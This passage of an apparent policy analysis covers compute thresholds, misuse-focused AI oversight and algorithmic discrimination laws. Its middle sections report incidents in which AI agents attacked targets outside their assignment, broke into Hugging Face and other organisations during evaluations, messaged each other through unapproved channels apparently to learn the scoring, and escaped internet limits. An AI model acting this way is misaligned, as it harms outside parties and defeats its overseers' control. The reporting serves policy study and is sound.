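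However, the later tests can't catch a dangerous small model, because only models above the compute threshold have to take them. They can only release large models found to be harmless from further duties. Heim and Koessler respond that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute, so other laws would still cover some of the harm. How much the threshold misses depends on whether dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds by arguing that the frontier models had always been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 made that argument harder to defend for individual models, though dangerous abilities may still appear first at the companies with the most compute overall.

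### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes applying frontier AI rules to companies instead of models. Its sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. OpenAI would qualify regardless of how much compute went into GPT-5, since Epoch AI puts its projected 2025 spending on research compute alone at about $9 billion. The rules could then cover all of a company's risky activities, including its work with small models. The paper notes that o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release.

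Some of the risks they describe don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal an algorithm, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models could work together on a task. A developer might combine a highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker one that has it. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

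They also argue that compute rules are hard to administer. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, someone has to decide whether that work counts towards the small model's compute. The same goes for failed runs and for learning that continues after release. Heim and Koessler thought the exact counting method mattered little because training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would soon take leading models well past any threshold. But Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Counting rules matter more when models stay close to a threshold for longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

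Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered applying the rules to any model with a demonstrated dangerous ability, but they worry that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. That is a serious objection to using test results as the sole trigger, and it makes spending an attractive alternative because a company can't avoid measuring what it spends.

A spending trigger is much less useful once a dangerous ability becomes cheap. At the chip rental prices Heim and Koessler use, a training run of 10^24 operations costs about $700,000. A small company could afford that without spending close to $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their proposal targets new risks from frontier development and that other rules would have to deal with the rest. Under their proposal, the law would regulate companies instead of models, but it would still be based on the idea that danger starts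 with whoever spends the most.

### What legislators have changed

California has moved partway towards regulating companies. The governor vetoed its earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047*. SB 53 kept the compute threshold but replaced the training cost with the developer's revenue. According to the committee's later analysis of SB 53, legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped independent audits to address opposition, so bargaining explains at least part of the change. Revenue is also a poor substitute for research spending, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would escape the heavier duties.

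New York removed a provision that addressed one of the known gaps. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original Act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training compute for frontier models. It also had a $5 million test for distilled models with capabilities similar to the larger ones. The amended Act has no distillation test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, then reached a compromise with its sponsor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her stated objection that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", which does not suggest that distillation had become less of a concern.

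Both states narrowed their laws by adding a revenue test, so a developer has the heavier duties only if it meets both the compute test and the revenue test. The evidence about small models was a reason to add an alternative criterion instead, such as a capability test for models below the compute threshold. The EU Act has had an alternative criterion from the start.

The EU's dispute has been mainly about the number. In August 2025, MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher line to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision, and the Commission was planning one. It had already explained in guidelines that July how developers could contest the presumption with evidence about a model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose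 AI models* (2025) describes. But Bertuzzi (2026) found in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number, though tens of models were likely to pass the old one within months. The general-purpose rules became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Lewis found that agencies are often abolished after a change of party, and the order's compute threshold seems to have ended the same way. Its removal is weak evidence about whether 10^26 was a good number.

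The American state laws partly meet the test for resistance to evidence, because experts knew of contrary evidence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favours using compute in governance, had warned that hardware and software progress would erode many such measures. Legislators in both states adopted the 10^26 threshold after o1 had shown that inference mattered, and California's legislators acknowledged in the law itself that smaller developers might be dangerous. But legislators may have had good reasons to keep compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to abandon it, admit that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a model's properties. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds alone, combine them with other measures or avoid them altogether.

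The EU is a weaker case of resistance because its law can cover a model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP without an amendment. Keeping that threshold means the rules apply to more and more models, which is a nuisance for developers and regulators but doesn't by itself exclude dangerous models.

The benefits of shared definitions may now help keep the American compute threshold in place. A company that operates in both California and New York can comply more easily when the states' definitions match, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with federal definitions where it can. The department's first recommendations, due by January 2027, must address how to keep the definition of a frontier model up to date with the most advanced models. A review limited to that question will not cover dangerous models that are less advanced.

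## What happens when AI oversight is built around misuse?

Unlike a compute threshold, which starts with the model, the misuse theory starts with the user, typically someone who wants to make a pathogen or a nerve agent, or break into a hospital's network, but can't do it alone. The main concern is uplift, the extra success such a person gets from the model compared with what they could manage using the internet. Officials have sometimes combined this theory with others. Before Britain hosted an AI safety summit in 2023, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* gave priority to both misuse and loss of control, in which an advanced system stops acting as its makers intend and they can't bring it back under control.

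### Testing, refusing and restricting

The misuse theory leads to capability tests, refusals and restricted access. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025) dates to May 2025, explains how the British government's testers work. They had built more than 80 automated tests for cyberattacks, the hardest of which require roughly an expert's skill. These tests are quick to run but tend to understate what a sophisticated attacker could get a model to do, so cyber and AI specialists also probe the model by hand and record how much human help it needs.

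To test refusals, the institute wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, some openly harmful and others ambiguous. It reworded each request many times and gave them to a range of models. Another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledges that the test covers only single questions in text and measures only compliance, which does not show how useful a model would be to a criminal.

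The institute also studies how to give defenders better access to a model's cyber skills than attackers get. OpenAI has tried something similar with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The US administration has also restricted access to models, imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

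Refusals and access rules limit what customers can do with a model. Inside the company, developers often switch refusals off because nobody can measure a model's abilities while it declines to answer. In May 2026, the US standards agency NIST confirmed in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give government testers models with reduced safeguards or none.

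### What changed when Britain's institute took a new name

Britain's AI Safety Institute began with a remit broader than misuse. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission to minimise surprise from advances in AI and listed four areas for early tests: capabilities that help malicious users, harms to society (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The institute was not a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model.

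On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose subjects include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and ten days later he told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

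That is hard to reconcile with what the 2023 paper said about bias. Kyle said other parts of his department dealt with discrimination, including through a competition that funds work on fairness, but that doesn't test the newest models before release. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected instead to the new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI.

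Loss of control remained part of the institute's work. In the same statement to MPs, Kyle cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that harm might come from the models themselves, and said the institute would be critical to dealing with it. The research agenda of May 2025 includes a team on autonomous systems. The team borrowed methods for tracing failures from nuclear power and aviation, and built 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet.

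The AI Security Institute's work has since grown, and it now has control and alignment teams alongside the one that counters misuse. The institute's *Our priority research areas* describes control as preventing a system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, and alignment as designing one that doesn't try. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2026) put the funding consortium for alignment research at up to £27 million. Early in 2026, the institute advertised jobs in a new team on risks from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), because risk models for agents were much less developed than those for cyber and chemical or biological attacks.

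The criticism that the institute is too narrow therefore applies much more to its treatment of discrimination than to its treatment of loss of control. The 2026 job advert does suggest that work on misuse began with an advantage, which would make sense if specialists in weapons and hacking brought established methods with them.

### From safety to standards in Washington

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covered national security, public safety and individual rights. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the Trump administration was turning the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity,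 biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its description of the center dropped individual rights and did not mention keeping AI under human control. The center's new duties were to examine rival countries' models for hidden flaws and to resist foreign regulation of American technology. It kept the institute's testing, voluntary agreements with developers and work on standards, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged its main role "more or less the same".

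The center's staff soon took up a subject the statement had left out. In January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company, they published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked companies and researchers about the security of AI agents. One of the three risks it covered was that a model might pursue "misaligned objectives" and threaten other people's systems or data even if no attacker had tampered with it. The staff asked how the risk differs when a company uses agents internally and when many agents work together. They also told respondents not to send comments on people misusing agents for cyberattacks.

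Mahoney and Thelen would probably call this conversion, since officials used a security mandate to study loss of control. Wilson expected staff to neglect work outside their central task, which these staff did not do, though many of them came from the old institute and may just have continued their earlier work. MeriTalk connected the request with a White House effort to move NIST from evaluating existential risk towards security practices, so how staff labelled the subject may have mattered as much as the subject itself.

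The center's worst problems have had little to do with its theory of risk, and a broader theory would not have helped it much. According to Transformer, the White House removed the center's new director four days into his job in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The center kept testing models, but no company or agency had to act on the results. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the center had been renamed again, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI", and had no permanent head. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

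The theory of risk behind an oversight body still affects which problems it ignores. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

### Does the evidence support the misuse theory?

The best experiment on biological misuse found no significant uplift from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

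Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are roughly compatible with AI nearly doubling a novice's chance of success. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, so they are now old. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects or newer models.

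The theory may also be wrong to focus, as it usually does, on malicious beginners. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own product, not a trial, but trials with novices can't show how much a model helps skilled groups.

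The case is stronger for cyberattacks, because people have already used AI to carry them out. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Models' cyber capabilities have grown quickly since then. OpenAI treated a model as "High" risk for cybersecurity for the first time in February 2026, and in September it rated Astra "Critical", its top level. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that newer models exceeded the earlier trend on the institute's cyber tasks.

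However, a model that can break into a network for a criminal can also do so without being asked. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes an experiment in which the institute ran a pre-release Astra with its cyber safeguards off. The model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Rising scores on cyber tests therefore support worries about both misuse and loss of control. Distinguishing between the two takes a test like this one, which records what the model does without being told to.

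### Break-ins without a malicious user

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, someone attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that the likely attackers were its own agents, which it had been putting through a cybersecurity evaluation (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

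In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published its own inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

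On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. Code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI reported that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

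The tools for preventing misuse were of little use in these cases. Restricting access keeps outsiders from using a model, but the users here were the developer's own staff. Refusals can't do much in a test that requires the model to attack something. Several of the break-ins began during capability tests, which are supposed to warn of danger before release.

The incidents don't prove the theory that misaligned AI will escape human control. Anthropic described its evaluations as misconfigured, and a model told to hack a practice target may attack a real one because it can't tell the difference. Negligence explains much of that, but less of what happened at OpenAI, where hundreds of agents cooperated through an unapproved channel. The reports also can't show how often such incidents happen, because they cover only the break-ins that someone noticed and omit the number of tests that ended without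 one.

### Which laws apply inside the company?

Laws based on misuse tend to attach duties to a model's release, because that is when outsiders get access to it. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers' published safety plans to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk, by default every three months.

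The duty to report incidents is narrower. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and any catastrophe as the law defines it. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception. If an intrusion into another company hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, the developer would have to report it only under the deception rule. The agents' unapproved messages at OpenAI might qualify under that rule, but a lawyer could argue either way. New York's amended RAISE Act borrows much of California's text.

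The EU's AI Act is ambiguous about whether it covers models used only inside a company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Those duties became enforceable only about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

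Older hacking laws have a similar gap. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know the access is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have intended a break-in. A victim could still sue for negligence, but a lawsuit compensates for one incident and doesn't help regulators monitor the next test.

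### What companies and governments did next

The companies acted first. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI stopped other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). None of these steps depended on finding a malicious user. They were costly, which suggests that both companies took the evidence seriously,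 but they were also voluntary, so the companies could reverse them at any time.

Anthropic also committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role that leaves for government testing.

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it was not a response to it. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord extends oversight beyond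 a product's users to how the company runs itself, which is a change of category on the scale used for the older regimes. But it is voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

It is too early to say that any of this shows resistance to evidence. Legislators have had only a few months since July, far less time than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had before Three Mile Island. But CAISI's experts were already aware of these issues, since they had asked about misaligned agents and internal use in January. When Congress began asking in August why CAISI no longer published its reports on models, the center had published none for about two months, including all of July.

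## What happened to laws built around algorithmic discrimination?

New York City and Colorado had both passed laws against algorithmic discrimination by 2025. That year, Britain's AI testing institute dropped bias from its work, and its American counterpart's remit stopped covering individual rights. New York City has kept its law but rarely enforced it. Colorado's legislators replaced theirs before it applied to anyone.

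### How New York City's audit works

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain software to assess candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to predict or classify, and substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules recognise three ways a tool can meet the second condition. The employer can rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use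 it to overrule a human's conclusion. The law therefore covers an employer that gives a software score the most weight, but not one that uses the same software's score as one of five equal criteria. It applies to software that screens applicants, but not to software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite, because those people have not applied yet.

An employer with a covered tool has to take four steps:

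1. It engages an auditor who has no financial interest in the tool and took no part in building, selling or using it.
2. The auditor takes records of the tool's past use, or test data if the records are too thin, and works out how often the tool favours each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor may not guess anyone's race or sex, and may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.
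3. The employer posts a summary of the results on its website.
4. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer tells candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough.

The notice must also explain how to request an accommodation. But *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, points out that the employer doesn't have to offer a human assessment instead unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

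### What an impact ratio can detect

The auditor's main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. American employment lawyers usually compare this ratio with 0.80, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio is a sign of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. It may also lead the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to investigate.

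Local Law 144 sets no minimum score. An employer whose tool scores 0.60 can publish that number and keep using the tool under this law, although federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

Some tools score applicants and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which may differ from the share the employer selects. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the published ratio is still 1.0 even though women reached an interview a quarter as often as men.

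The audit also doesn't test whether the tool works. A tool that selects four in ten applicants at random will pick about 40 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, so its ratio will be about 1.0. With 100 people in each group, the ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance about one time in five, but with 1,000 in each group it would almost never do so. A worthless tool could therefore look biased or fair in an audit, depending on how many people applied.

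An even ratio doesn't prove fairness either. If 60 of the women and 40 of the men could do the job well, and the tool picks 40 capable people from each group, the ratio is 1.0 even though the tool rejects 20 capable women and no capable men. The audit also leaves out some kinds of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to compare age groups, but Wright and colleagues note that the first algorithmic hiring bias case the EEOC settled, in 2023, involved software that automatically rejected older applicants.

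### Who published an audit?

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

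These numbers don't show how often employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer uses no such tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere, an effect of the law that an audit would not record. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

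The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.80 before the study began. The researchers can't prove that employers hid bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that uses the published audit as evidence could cost far more. The 2 per cent rule also let employers leave out a fifth of all ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

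### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city had taken the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). These companies had at least tried to comply, so the count is weak evidence about companies that published no audit.

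The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, 75 per cent of the calls were misdirected, according to DLA Piper. An operator told one caller to raise the matter with the employer. Complaints would probably be rare even if the hotline worked perfectly, because rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the city had this power and rarely used it.

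The enforcing agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the complaint process, review audits more carefully and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations that nobody had complained about. It cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it rarely looks for violations.

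A month after the audit, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) became law without the mayor's signature. It requires the technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, in hiring and in their daily work, and to collect the employees' views. The study goes beyond selection rates, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it, expires once the department submits its report, and does not change the bias audit. In an August note on AI rules for employers, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) identified the Comptroller's audit as the development to watch under Local Law 144.

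New York City only partly meets the test for resistance to evidence. Its officials knew about the Cornell study, since they used its list, and they kept the law's design. But the study and the audit showed that the remedy was producing little information, not that the city was wrong to worry about biased hiring software. The auditors' interviews suggest that it was right to worry. The limits of the impact ratio are a better reason to widen the theory, and they were clear from the arithmetic before the law took effect.

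### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, required much more of companies than an audit. Both the developers of high-risk AI systems and the deployers, the firms that use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024) reports that the act defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people on protected grounds, and compares the act with the EU's AI Act, which has its own list of high-risk uses. Colorado counted a system as high-risk if it played a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as those on hiring, loans and housing.

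Deployers needed a risk management programme. They also had to assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of modifying it, as HR Dive reported. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that took the steps listed in the act, such as giving deployers information about the system, was presumed to have used reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

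JD Supra reports that the governor signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In 2025 they passed SB 25B-004, which postponed the effective date to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. It made six constitutional claims, including that the act violated free speech and equal protection. In its complaint, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI called the act an attempt to build the state's preferred views into AI systems. It particularly objected to an exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

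The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent even unintentional disparities between groups, and by exempting some deliberate ones. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) links the intervention to an executive order of December 2025 that created a task force for AI litigation.

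In a passage of its complaint reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the federal government writes that "outputs inevitably include disparities" and objects that companies will adjust their systems by race or sex to remove them. The government thus acknowledges that software produces unequal results, but not that it discriminates, since a disparity isn't proof of discrimination. The dispute was about what a state may require companies to do about unequal results, and no court has decided it.

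### What replaced it

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, a week after the federal government intervened. The House passed it by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate gave final approval by 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. A working group had already drafted a replacement, so the process was somewhat less rushed than it looks. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes several provisions that ended up in the act, including three years of record-keeping and rules from the attorney general on how to notify people of adverse decisions.

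| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after modifications | None |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Decisions covered | Consequential decisions about individuals | Consequential decisions about individuals |
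| Start | February 2026, then June 2026; never applied | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A company must tell people that it uses a covered system to influence such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language and explain the system's role.

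The person can then ask how to correct wrong personal data and can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the system's output. The right to correct data doesn't extend to scores or predictions. A job applicant could have a wrong employment date fixed but could challenge a score only by persuading the human reviewer to disregard it.

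Colorado's act is now broader than New York City's law in one respect, because it covers a system if the output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The employer that uses a score as one of five equal criteria would probably fall under Colorado's act, though New York City's law does not cover it. However, Colorado's act exempts many insurers and health-care providers that are subject to other rules, except in their employment decisions.

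Developers and deployers can still be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and the new act requires courts to divide the fault between them. It also voids contracts that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. But it doesn't require anyone to look for discrimination in advance, whereas the 2024 act would have made companies check for it every year. A case now begins when someone who has already lost a job or a loan suspects discrimination.

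### Can anyone enforce the new act yet?

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court. He can skip this step if the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of a full-time post.

The attorney general must also write rules by 1 January 2027. His department published a draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft sets detailed standards for when a system "materially influences" a decision, what companies must disclose after an adverse decision, and what counts as meaningful human review. It would also extend duties to developers in the middle of the supply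 chain.

The xAI lawsuit is still delaying enforcement. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause that the state had accepted, and the order covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in that year's legislative session. xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final rules. The attorney general may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket showed no such request as of 16 November.

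If, for example, the attorney general adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI has until 28 January to file. If the court takes three months after that, it rules on 28 April, and violations up to 12 May go unpunished. The order's wording doesn't limit this protection to xAI, and no other official can enforce the act, so companies could ignore the act for its first four months without a penalty from the state. The lawsuit may also become much weaker, since xAI's complaint challenged a duty that no longer exists.

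### Whose account of the change is right?

Supporters of the 2024 act considered it basic protection for people who can't see how companies judge them. Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* quotes one supporter who hoped it would guard against "biased or error-prone AI systems". The case for the law therefore included error from the start, and the rights to correction and human review suit error better than bias. On this view, the replacement gives up prevention and leaves individuals to protect themselves.

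Employers objected mainly to the cost of compliance. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) calls the assessments, programmes and annual reviews "onerous". The federal government also argued that such laws push developers to produce false results. That could happen if a company evened out selection rates by ignoring real differences in qualifications. But Colorado's 2024 act covered only unlawful disparities, so it is unclear how often it would have had that effect.

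Both industry groups and their critics were divided at the Senate hearing on the replacement. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the ACLU of Colorado, a disability coalition and the Colorado Technology Association among its supporters. Consumer Reports, several labour representatives, the state Chamber of Commerce and a trade group for consumer data companies asked for amendments. Civil rights groups may have supported the bill because they liked the new rights, or because they preferred a weaker law to one that the attorney general had agreed not to enforce.

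New findings about harm don't seem to have caused the change. The governor had reservations on the day he signed the 2024 act, and the act never applied, so there was never any experience of how it worked. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Weiser as sceptical before the federal government joined the lawsuit. Legislators may have learned something about the costs of compliance, which is a legitimate reason to revise a law, but none of this showed that hiring or lending software discriminates less than they had feared.

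### A regime that dropped its theory

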